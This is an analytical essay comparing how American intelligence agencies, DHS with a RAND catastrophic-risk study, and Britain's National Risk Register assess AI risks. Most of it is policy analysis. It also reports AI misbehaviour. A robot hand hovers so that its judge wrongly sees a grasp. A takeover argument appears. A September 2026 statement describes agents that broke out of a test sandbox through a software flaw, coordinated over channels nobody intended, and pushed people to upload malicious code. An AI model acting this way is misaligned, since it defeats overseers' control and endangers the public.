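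Much of the passage is still about competition. ODNI called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that leading in it gave the United States "first-mover advantage". "Other global powers' robust progress" was challenging that advantage. The quick check for the competition framing is to imagine an ally in the rival's place. It gives an odd result here because the agencies hardly distinguished allies from rivals. In the passage on quantum computing, they named the European Union, Japan and Britain beside China as investors hoping to be first.

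In 2026 the agencies called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it still aimed to lead by 2030. They credited its progress to talented people, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships, whereas in 2025 they had written about theft, cyber operations and sanctions evasion. They also wrote that other powers were building their own AI industries because of America's lead. Relations between the United States and China had improved by 2026, and elsewhere in that year's assessment the agencies mentioned a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea in October 2025. The improvement may have affected the wording, but this is a guess.

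The agencies portrayed AI as a weapon when describing recent conflicts, in which they said it had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". They named neither the conflicts nor the armies, which may well include America's own. Three pages later, in the section on war, they wrote that war's "fundamental principles" had not changed, a calmer statement that is compatible with the first. They also wrote there that uncrewed aircraft combined with commercial satellite pictures and AI would put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. In Ukraine, they had watched both sides devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

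The passage on human control has no parallel in the 2024 and 2025 accounts of AI. After describing how quickly generative AI was developing, the agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. They later listed military uses of AI and its use by intelligence analysts to search very large collections of data. They added that these applications needed careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before they were widely deployed.

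This is the autonomous-risk framing, and it applies to American systems as much as foreign ones. The intelligence analysts in the passage are presumably the agencies' own. The paragraph covers "all industries and domains", though Defense One read its sentence about autonomy as a warning about warfare. Its broad scope makes it closer to Clapper's worries of 2016 than to anything Coats wrote in 2017 or 2018.

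The passage offers little as intelligence, though, because the agencies gave no probability, example or date and did not describe what losing control would involve. "It is essential to make sure" is advice, which fits poorly with ODNI's rule against policy preferences. The phrase may have been mild enough to get through a long round of drafting.

### "Autonomously violate"

Gabbard went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March. She said people must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate" American interests "across all domains". The phrase is not in the assessment, but it appears in her prepared text, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and in the transcript of her remarks, Gabbard's *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026).

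She could have meant autonomous weapons, such as an enemy drone that chooses its own targets. Armed forces often use "domains" to mean land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and a few sentences later she talked about AI on the battlefield. She might also have meant loss of control.

The wording fits loss of control better than it fits an enemy's use of autonomous weapons. An enemy who launches a drone with orders to find American ships is still using it as intended, even if no officer approves each shot. Calling for humans to "remain in control" would be a strange response to that, because the threat comes from the enemy's humans being in control. Gabbard also described the threat as coming from the machines, with no person behind them. The assessment she was presenting uses "domain" loosely, for intelligence work as well as for space and cyberspace.

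On the other hand, she described nothing specific to loss of control, such as a system that resists being switched off. A weapon that attacked targets its commander had not chosen would fit both meanings, and she may not have separated them. The sentence is best read as a general warning that includes loss of control, without any estimate of how likely it is.

It is harder to establish whether the warning also came from the agencies. At the hearing, Gabbard told viewers that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment and not her "personal views or opinions". She added "the IC assesses" (IC stands for intelligence community) to many sentences of the prepared text. She added it to a sentence about how fast AI is advancing, just before the words about control, but not to the warning itself. She also left out China's goal of leading by 2030 and changed "risks" from the spread of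 AI to "serious risks".

Gabbard's prepared text did not always summarise the assessment reliably. In it, she stated that American strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's uranium enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. The agencies had written that Iran intended to try to recover from the damage to its nuclear sites. When she spoke to the senators, she dropped "obliterated" and said that Iran had been trying to recover. She kept the words about machines, which is some reason to think they were deliberate, but it does not show that analysts wrote them.

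Her statement also said more than the report about AI and cyber threats. The assessment's section on cyber threats covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI, and the chapter on technology says only that AI has the potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". Gabbard gave a probability, saying that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, and mentioned an extortion campaign of August 2025 in which "cyber actors" had used an AI tool. She did not identify them in either version of her statement. Defense One reported that she had described a "China-run" operation, but nothing in her words supports this.

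### What dropped out

The main complaint in Defense One's article was that neither the 2026 report nor the hearing had any meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. The report mentions disinformation once, in a list of Russia's methods short of war, without reference to AI. The agencies wrote that generative AI can produce "realistic video and audio", but they were describing the technology, not warning about it.

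AI had become more prominent in the assessment while the agencies described fewer ways of misusing it, as a comparison of three editions shows.

| Danger involving AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes and influence campaigns | China and Russia, with a general warning about deepfakes | China and Russia, with examples | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance and repression | Chinese mass surveillance; repression of critics abroad | Chinese mass surveillance | Not mentioned |
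| Chemical weapons | AI might help to develop new ones | Not mentioned | Only "weapons and systems design" in general |
| Cyber attacks | AI-generated viruses | Chinese plans to "enable attack networks" | A possible influence on attack and defence |
| Use in war | Chinese research on targeting and missile guidance | Russian use in Ukraine | Influence on targeting in recent conflicts |
| A rival's lead | "Winners and followers" | China's strategy for 2030 | China as "the most capable competitor" |
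| Human control of AI | Not in the technology section | Not mentioned | "Essential" |

The propaganda had probably not stopped. The day before the hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Elections to Congress were also due in November.

Defense One linked the omission to politics. It reported that over the previous two years, Republicans and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end programmes that monitored misinformation, and shut down a State Department office that worked on the problem. An administration that had done this would have little wish to warn publicly that foreign fakes were getting better.

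But Trump was also president in March 2025, when the agencies wrote about fictitious Chinese news presenters, so his presence alone cannot explain the omission a year later. One possible explanation is that the analysts had probably done much of the work on the 2025 edition before he took office that January. Another is that the agencies dropped AI's part in foreign influence when they reorganised the report and cut foreign influence in general. The 2025 edition had separate headings for "malign influence" by China, Russia and Iran, and the 2026 edition has none. This makes it less likely that anyone objected to the mention of AI as such, but the omission is no less political, because somebody still had to decide that foreign influence no longer deserved a heading.

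The agencies also stopped linking terrorist propaganda with AI. In 2026 they reported that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had increased its media output, without mentioning AI, although Burns had brought up AI-generated videos from the same region two years earlier.

### Whose priorities

In the introductions to both the 2021 and 2026 editions, ODNI promised "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence". In 2021 and 2024 it also warned that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance. The 2025 and 2026 editions do not include this warning. Gabbard told senators that the 2026 edition followed the order of the president's National Security Strategy, beginning with the homeland.

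There is a case for this order, because decision-makers will find an assessment easier to use if it follows the order in which they think. Any order is partly arbitrary, which was roughly Clapper's view when he declined to rank threats in 2016. An order is also not a judgement, since analysts can put the border first and still report something unwelcome about it, as they did in 2026 when they wrote that the forces behind migration remained "largely unchanged" despite the fall in crossings.

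The strategy is a policy document, and if the president uses it to supply the assessment's priorities, legislators who want to check whether those priorities are right can't use the assessment to do so. Structure also affects content. The 2025 edition's structure left no room for AI dangers that were not tied to a hostile state. A president's strategy can therefore influence what the agencies report even if no one alters their judgements.

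The evidence on the judgements themselves is more favourable to the agencies. Their wording on Iran's nuclear sites differed from the director's prepared claim, and she moved towards their version. A review in the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest (2026) found the assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the analysis in the National Security Strategy, which would be surprising if the agencies had merely copied the strategy. The review also criticised the agencies for hedging on particular cyber operations then under way against the United States.

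The two largest changes in how the 2026 assessment treated AI both suited the White House. AI moved to the front of the document, and Defense One noted that it had taken up a growing share of the administration's attention. AI-made disinformation disappeared from the document, and the administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The warning about human control did not match any obvious White House priority, so it is more likely to be something the analysts wanted to include. The promise of independence is more believable for what the agencies wrote in 2026 than for what they left out.

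## The US Department of Homeland Security: two ways of assessing AI

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which is responsible for borders, disaster relief and the protection of infrastructure, has sponsored two very different accounts of AI. Its yearly Homeland Threat Assessment treats AI as something that hostile states and criminals use. The other account, a study that the research organisation RAND carried out because of a law passed in 2022, looked thirty years ahead and assessed whether AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, including through failures of the AI itself.

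### The yearly assessment

DHS published its first Homeland Threat Assessment in October 2020. The *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023), issued in September for 2024, was the first since ChatGPT's release. The department's intelligence staff focused on "the most direct, pressing threats" of the coming year and grouped them under four of the department's missions: public safety, borders and immigration, critical infrastructure, and economic security.

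AI comes at the end of the summary, after terrorism, drugs, migration and China's economic practices, and has no section of its own. DHS grouped technological advances with climate change and natural disasters as things that could "compound many of these threats". It wrote that easily available AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics".

The best evidence concerns propaganda. DHS reported that hundreds of websites had used a public chatbot to write their content, some of it false or misleading. In April 2023 a news site under Chinese government control used generative AI to repeat a false claim, already in circulation, that the United States was running a biological weapons laboratory in Kazakhstan. In June an account belonging to the Russian broadcaster RT shared a deepfake video that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. DHS thought generative AI would make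 such campaigns cheaper and their language more natural, which matters because clumsy English often reveals a foreign author.

DHS also wrote that hackers were using AI to develop new tools that would let them attack more victims, faster and with less chance of detection. The trade publication MeriTalk took this as a warning about critical infrastructure in particular.

A short passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons goes slightly beyond the tool framing. DHS wrote that the use of AI in science could lead to the "deliberate and incidental creation of novel chemical compounds" that endanger public health. For example, a chemist who uses AI to look for a medicine might produce a poison by accident. This would not require an enemy, although the AI may have worked as its designers intended. The intelligence agencies included a similar remark about chemical weapons in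 their 2024 report. In June 2024, DHS released a separate report on how AI could help "malign actors" plan and carry out such attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

DHS released the next edition, for 2025, on 2 October 2024. Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High* lists the edition's main dangers to public safety as terrorism, illegal drugs, influence operations and transnational repression. Rowe's *US Homeland Security Assessment* summarises the sources of danger as violent extremists, international criminal organisations, hostile states and malicious cyber actors. These are all people or groups, so AI fits most naturally as something they might use.

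### A law about catastrophes

The second account began with a bill that Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced in June 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have set up an interagency committee. The version that Congress passed that December gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in consultation with other departments.

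The Act, now in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under the Act, a risk is existential only if it could end with humanity dying out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to establish the subject, also counts as existential those outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, for example because a superintelligence was badly programmed. Under the Act's definitions, an AI system that took power and kept humanity alive would count as a catastrophe but not an existential one.

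Congress asked for expert estimates covering the next thirty years and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples. It did not name AI, but it included "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. RAND's researchers interpreted this as AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. The word "accidental" matters most for AI because it required them to consider unintended harm.

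The department's first report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter of 31 October 2024, announced the resulting study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). They wrote it at a research centre that RAND runs for DHS, and noted that the results did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. Readers could easily miss this, and two weeks after the newsletter Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described the assessment as published by DHS.

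Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each hazard and did no new experiments or modelling. They found most of the research through a search on 11 September 2023 for work published since 2013. They then described how each hazard could cause harm, what the harm might be, how good the evidence was and what governments could do.

The study covered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes people's loss of control over their surroundings. It used this broad approach because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still bring society to a halt. A study that counted only deaths would have included less about AI.

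### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues concluded that AI mainly makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". AI does harm through the people and systems that rely on it, not by physical force as an asteroid does. This could happen because a malicious person uses it, or because it influences an important system in ways that conflict with human goals. Willis and colleagues identified five factors that could contribute to this harm, and their examples fall into three framings.

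| Factor | Example in the study | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give dangerous information to malicious people | Software for discovering drugs, with its goal changed to reward toxicity, proposed new chemical weapons | Tool |
| Designers may give AI a goal that differs from what they want | A robot hand learned to hover between a camera and a ball, so that the person judging it thought it had grabbed the ball | Autonomous risk |
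| AI can fail in unfamiliar conditions | Facial-analysis programs misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women in the worst case, but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men | Autonomous risk |
| Attackers can deceive AI | Stickers on a stop sign prevented a car's vision system from recognising it | Vulnerability |
| People may not notice or be able to correct errors | A lawyer submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented | Autonomous risk |

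These examples are minor next to a global catastrophe, so the argument depends on how such failures could spread. The study's account of nuclear war is the most detailed. The researchers thought it least likely that a badly designed AI system would launch a weapon by itself. They worried more that a faulty warning system might convince a leader that an attack had begun, and the leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it overestimated its AI's ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles. A person makes the final decision in both cases, so a rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would not be enough to prevent them.

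On pandemics, the researchers were concerned that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but they emphasised that an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to make it.

As an example of economic disruption, the researchers cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software. As in Clapper's 2016 stock-market example, the software may not have been AI. The researchers thought that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems were than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

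*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, similarly warns that AI worsens existing risks from cyber attacks, fake media and weapons of mass destruction, and adds that it creates new risks.

### Losing the power to decide

The study covers two ways people could lose the power to make decisions, one of them gradual. People tend to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it, and a job applicant or prisoner may be unable to find out why an algorithm decided against them. Willis and colleagues listed the loss of human decision-making among the slower-moving dangers, which resemble what Britain calls chronic risks.

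The other is a takeover. In the argument they present, AI becomes more capable than people, has goals that conflict with theirs, and takes power and resources to achieve its own. People might not understand what it is doing or be able to stop it.

The researchers found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". They thought its likelihood over a century could not be known. They wrote that even if people lost control of a very capable system, it was unclear what the system would then do to cause a catastrophe. They dismissed descriptions of such a catastrophe as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

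Asking for a specific account of how the harm would happen is reasonable, but a lack of evidence that something could happen does not show that it is impossible, especially when the researchers also called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Elsewhere in the study, they warned readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability. Most of the literature they drew on dates from before the autumn of 2023. AI has become far more capable since then, so their thirty-year judgement needs revisiting.

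Their summary lists "human disempowerment" among the most significant possible consequences of AI but leaves out the doubts in the chapter. An official who read only the summary would probably take the possibility of an AI takeover more seriously than the researchers did.

### Why the two accounts differ

DHS wrote that AI could "compound" other threats, and RAND's researchers similarly wrote that it could "amplify" them. They differed mainly on what AI could make worse and whether an enemy had to be involved.

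The short time horizon explains some of this, since an analyst asked about the next twelve months has little reason to discuss superintelligence. But an AI system that controls part of a power grid could fail within a year, so the horizon does not explain why the 2023 summary mentions only adversaries' use of AI.

The mandate explains more, because DHS's analysts organised their work around the department's missions, most of which involve stopping somebody. Congress, by contrast, told the department to look at particular hazards, including accidental ones. If Congress had asked the same analysts to assess accidents involving AI, they would presumably have written about them.

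Who wrote each assessment affected the evidence it used. Intelligence analysts can report what a Russian broadcaster did in June, while RAND's researchers relied mostly on published studies, including laboratory demonstrations of how AI fails. The researchers also had more freedom to disagree with official opinion, but this did not make them more alarmed. Their longer time horizon and broader mandate led them to consider an AI takeover, and they found the evidence for it weak.

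### Scoring a risk without precedent

The Act calls for separate estimates of how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, "where reasonably feasible and credible". Willis and colleagues could do this for some natural hazards. They put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 0.0067 per cent a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent over thirty years, but gave no estimate of their own for AI.

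Instead, they reported surveys of experts. In 2016 and 2022, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 gave 2 per cent. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. If that last figure were reliable, an AI catastrophe would be about 25 times as likely over a generation as a supervolcanic eruption.

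The objection to such figures is that they have no solid basis, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to count as there is for volcanic eruptions. The researchers doubted that even carefully structured interviews with experts would help with a danger so new. They also thought that ranking very different hazards by probability would be more misleading than informative, because the numbers for a volcano and for AI would look equally well founded.

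The main reply is that governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger anyway. If the researchers give no number, officials will supply their own, and a danger without a score can easily be treated as one with a low score. A wide range would at least show how much experts disagree. The study reports such a range for nuclear war, from negligible to more than 80 per cent this century, although no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The Act also calls for an estimate of all global catastrophic risk combined, without the phrase "where reasonably feasible and credible".

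The researchers instead proposed describing how a catastrophe might unfold and looking for places to interrupt it. In the case of the false nuclear warning, a government could require confirmation from a separate system before anyone considered retaliation. It can see that this would help without knowing the probability of a false alarm. Governments can also test plans against many possible futures and choose the plans that work reasonably well in most of them.

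This is a good way to choose safeguards against one danger, but it is less useful for dividing money between AI and pandemics. A wide range of probabilities, clearly labeled as weakly supported, would be better for that than no figure. The researchers also partly judged likelihood. By writing that they had no compelling evidence of a takeover within thirty years, they encouraged readers to treat one as improbable, but they did not say how improbable.

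They had similar trouble with the ten-year forecast. One table in the study describes the risk from AI as "increasing", while the text beside it says the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence. Both could be true if the direction of the change is clearer than its size, but the researchers did not make this distinction consistently.

Other parts of the government also had difficulty assessing AI. Federal agencies had to send DHS assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of the assessments fully covered the six activities needed for a sound one.

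### After January 2025

DHS stopped publishing the Homeland Threat Assessment after President Trump returned to office. In March 2026, Newswav's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*, citing The Washington Post, reported that the latest published edition was from 2024. DHS kept writing the assessments, though. *Leaked Doc*, by the journalist Klippenstein, described an unreleased 2026 edition marked for official use only. It had the same four sections as before and named domestic extremists as the most active terrorist threat.

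The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act remains in force. PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, last updated in September 2026, summarises one of the Act's main requirements, that DHS add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. The Act also requires an exercise to test the strategy. Neither DHS nor FEMA appears to have published the additions or announced the exercise, though they may have done some of the work privately.

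Fewer people may be available to do this work. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026) reports that the administration removed more than 1,300 DHS staff who worked on preventing and responding to threats. The report is hostile to the administration, which it accuses of having "eviscerated" parts of the department, and the figure does not show whether any of those staff worked on catastrophic risk.

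RAND's study would have given emergency planners little help in responding to an AI disaster in any case. The researchers suggested shelters and food stockpiles for nuclear war, but marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because they could not tell what sort of disaster to prepare for. They instead suggested preventive measures such as safer design, human oversight, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development. They also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

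The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is not due until December 2033.

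## Britain's National Risk Register: AI as a long-term risk

RAND's researchers declined to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. British officials had a similar problem with the National Risk Register, where every risk needs a scenario and two scores, and they left AI off the scored list. Since 2023 the government has treated AI as a chronic risk, which it assesses separately and without scores. That choice became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026, when ministers began preparing for emergencies that AI agents might cause. (AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.)

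### How a risk gets its scores

The UK government has published the National Risk Register since 2008. The *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) was the first edition to share the structure and method of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which ministries and local emergency planners use. Hundreds of experts contribute to the classified assessment, and officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the version they finished in autumn 2022. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, wrote in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that the closer link let the government publish far more, and that the register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89.

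Each risk has an owner, usually a ministry, which assesses how likely and how harmful the risk's reasonable worst-case scenario is. Officials choose this scenario with help from experts, after discarding highly unlikely versions of the event. The likelihood score is the chance of the scenario happening at least once, within five years for accidents and natural hazards and within two for malicious acts. A low score for flooding would mean that a disastrous flood is improbable, even if small floods happen every winter.

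Officials convert their estimates into scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths (impact) | Economic cost (impact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is about five times as probable as the one below it, and the top band starts at only 25 per cent because every risk in the assessment is fairly improbable. The register also uses British intelligence analysts' scale of probability words, which is much like the American one. It labels a 5 to 25 per cent chance "highly unlikely" but scores it 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which can confuse readers who see the words before the numbers.

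Officials score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5: to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. In 2023 they wrote that they combined the seven scores into one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) states that the most severe consequences drive the result. Neither account includes a formula, so an outsider cannot recalculate a score. The government then plots the risks on a matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side.

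### A cyber attack on a water company

In July 2026 the government added a cyber attack on water infrastructure to the register. In the scenario, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, an attacker gets into the computers that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its system. A large population suffers major disruption to its water and sewerage, and recovery takes several months.

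Because the attack is malicious, officials assess its likelihood over the next two years by weighing the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of the target. They put the chance at 5 to 25 per cent, which is a likelihood score of 4. In the impact assessment, illness and deaths count towards human welfare, and struggling hospitals count towards essential services. The overall impact score is 3, or "moderate", meaning as many as 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

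The score is less exact than it appears. Attacks on data centres and on police systems, which the government added at the same time, have identical scores, although the harm would be very different. This is probably because the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes the group's average. In the 2026 matrix, cyber attacks share a single number, which is plotted at the same two scores.

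In 2023 the worst case for a cyber attack on the national electricity network was a total failure that would cut off every consumer without a generator, the cyber-security news site The Record reported. An accidental failure of the network scored 5 for impact, but cyber attacks as a group scored 3, an average that hid the severity of the worst case. That happened to put them in the same square as medium-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which ITPro reported under the headline *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*.

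AI can affect these scores without having its own entry. If it makes hackers more capable, their attacks become more likely and the likelihood score should rise. But the bands are wide, so the chance of an attack could quadruple from 6 to 24 per cent and still score 4. Cyber attacks as a group scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact in both 2023 and 2026, even though the UK government wrote in the 2026 guide that AI can make attacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. The scores alone show no effect from AI, although the comparison is rough because new risks had been added to the group by 2026.

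### AI enters the register

AI apparently did not appear in the 2017 or 2020 registers, as the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that the 2023 edition was the first to feature it. The 2020 edition had covered long-running problems, such as organised crime, alongside emergencies. When officials revised the classified assessment, they restricted both it and the register to acute risks, which they defined as "discrete events requiring an emergency response", and promised a new process for chronic ones. The government therefore added AI to the register just as it stopped using the register to assess chronic risks.

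The 2023 National Risk Register discusses AI only briefly. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities and risks. The register adds that AI has implications "spanning chronic and acute risks" and gives two examples. The first, an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, fits the tool framing. The second, a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handles AI badly, is close to the competition framing, but the register names no rival and attributes the potential loss to Britain's own mistakes.

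A box on AI appeared beside boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. Each of those included a figure: 1.2°C of warming, 7,600 British deaths a year from infections that resist treatment, and a yearly cost of at least £37 billion from organised crime. The AI box had no figures and named no specific harm. It mostly described the government's plans, including an international summit on AI safety and a central team to identify and monitor risks from AI.

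The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published on 16 January 2025, was the first edition to draw on what officials called a dynamic assessment, in which they reassess risks more regularly. This would suit a subject that changes as fast as AI, but the process was for acute risks, and the government still classed AI as a chronic risk.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government published the first result of this separate process, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism to plant pests. The Cabinet Office developed the method with the Government Office for Science. They argued that the usual assessment of probability and impact works less well for problems that last for decades and affect one another, so they instead reviewed published evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped the connections between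 risks.

The four-page entry on AI concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government attributed AI's rapid progress to breakthroughs in machine learning, greater computing power and very large training datasets. It wrote that the computing power used to train models was doubling every three to four months, a figure it took from a 2023 government review. Few companies can afford this much computing power, so a handful have come to dominate the market.

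Most of the harms in the entry fit the tool framing. Criminals can use generative AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, propagandists can use it to make convincing disinformation, and people with little skill can use it to carry out cyber attacks they could not have managed before. Officials also described data poisoning, in which attackers slip harmful material into a model's training data. This fits the vulnerability framing and recalls James Clapper's 2016 warning that attackers could deceive AI systems.

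Some of the other harms can occur without an attacker. A model that learns from biased data can make unfair decisions about people, which is a mild form of autonomous risk. Officials were also concerned about privacy, copyright, energy use and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. If companies automate office work, fewer people may have jobs and the government may collect less income tax. Unemployment, which was also on Clapper's list, fits none of the five framings.

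The most useful part of the entry for emergency planners is its links between AI and other risks. Officials linked AI to five other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of global technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. They also linked it to two kinds of emergency in the register, because AI could help to orchestrate more sophisticated cyber attacks and frontier models "may be used to design bioweapons". The introduction to the analysis gives businesses an example to discuss, which they could plan for without knowing its probability: AI-designed ransomware increases the number of attacks while firms cannot find enough skilled staff to defend themselves.

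British officials wrote that an AI arms race might develop in the longer term as countries sought economic and military advantage. They worried that a race would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage the misuse of AI, whichever country was ahead. American assessments of the same period treated China's possible lead as the danger.

The AI entry does not mention loss of control. Its closest references are to AI advances "outpacing safety measures" and to "serious and novel security risks" in the National Security Strategy. Officials did not explain why. The omission is odd because the first example remedy they list is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords quotes the institute's warning that, in a worst case, people could suffer "catastrophic, irreversible loss of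 control" over advanced systems. The director general of MI5 also raised the subject three months after the analysis appeared.

The omission could last until 2029. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as that year, and the existing analysis is described as a snapshot that will not necessarily be kept up to date.

### Questions in Parliament, and three later documents

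In his reply to Iqbal Mohamed's question of 20 February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the government reviews all the risks in the register so that it contains "the most appropriate scenarios" for emergency planning, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. On loss of control, he referred Mohamed to the technology ministry's own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society.

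His reply showed that part of the government had written loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no details, did not explain whether local planners or companies could see the scenarios, and gave no reason for keeping them out of the National Risk Register.

The technology ministry had received a separate question, also dated 20 February, about how departments were coordinating preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, replied on 5 March that AI models could pose new risks by "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", according to Parallel Parliament. He added that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and mentioned research by the AI Security Institute.

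The next register came out on 14 July 2026, with 95 entries that include 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. In its guide to the register, the UK government again gave AI as an example of a chronic risk, and none of the additions it described was a loss-of-control event. It did cite AI as part of the reason for several new risks. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release, connected the new cyber attack scenarios with the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The press release also called the register a planning tool and not a prediction. This weakens one possible reason for leaving out loss of control, since officials would not have to forecast such an event to plan for it.

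In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some had tried to persuade people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

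Narayan, by then minister for AI, also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he wrote that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But he also wrote that the organisations affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards. Both statements can be true if the standards require less than best practice, which is a reason to expect similar incidents elsewhere. He warned that AI could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if it became more capable faster than people learned to control it.

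He announced that £115 million would pay for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not mention the register.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, used the term "loss of control", which the chronic entry had left out, and defined it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The Cabinet Office promised to consider stronger protection for hospitals and utilities through a cyber security bill. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were also working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office said a major one "could play out quicker and wider than other major incidents".

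This describes a sudden event that requires an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. No newer register had appeared by early December, so the published list still did not include such a risk.

### Whether AI belongs among the chronic risks

The government had practical reasons for separating emergencies from long-running problems. The register's users run ambulance services, power stations and charities, and they need to know which emergencies to prepare for. Long-running problems usually need laws, research or investment, and an ambulance service can do little about them.

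Separating long-term risks from acute ones is sensible for much of what the AI entry describes. Nobody could put a date on the decline of trust in the news or run an emergency exercise for it, and a single score for AI would combine risks as different as unemployment and bioweapons. The separation makes less sense for emergencies in which AI is a cause. CLTR objected in 2023 that AI was missing from the acute risks even though officials had written that its effects were partly acute. CLTR's examples were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation.

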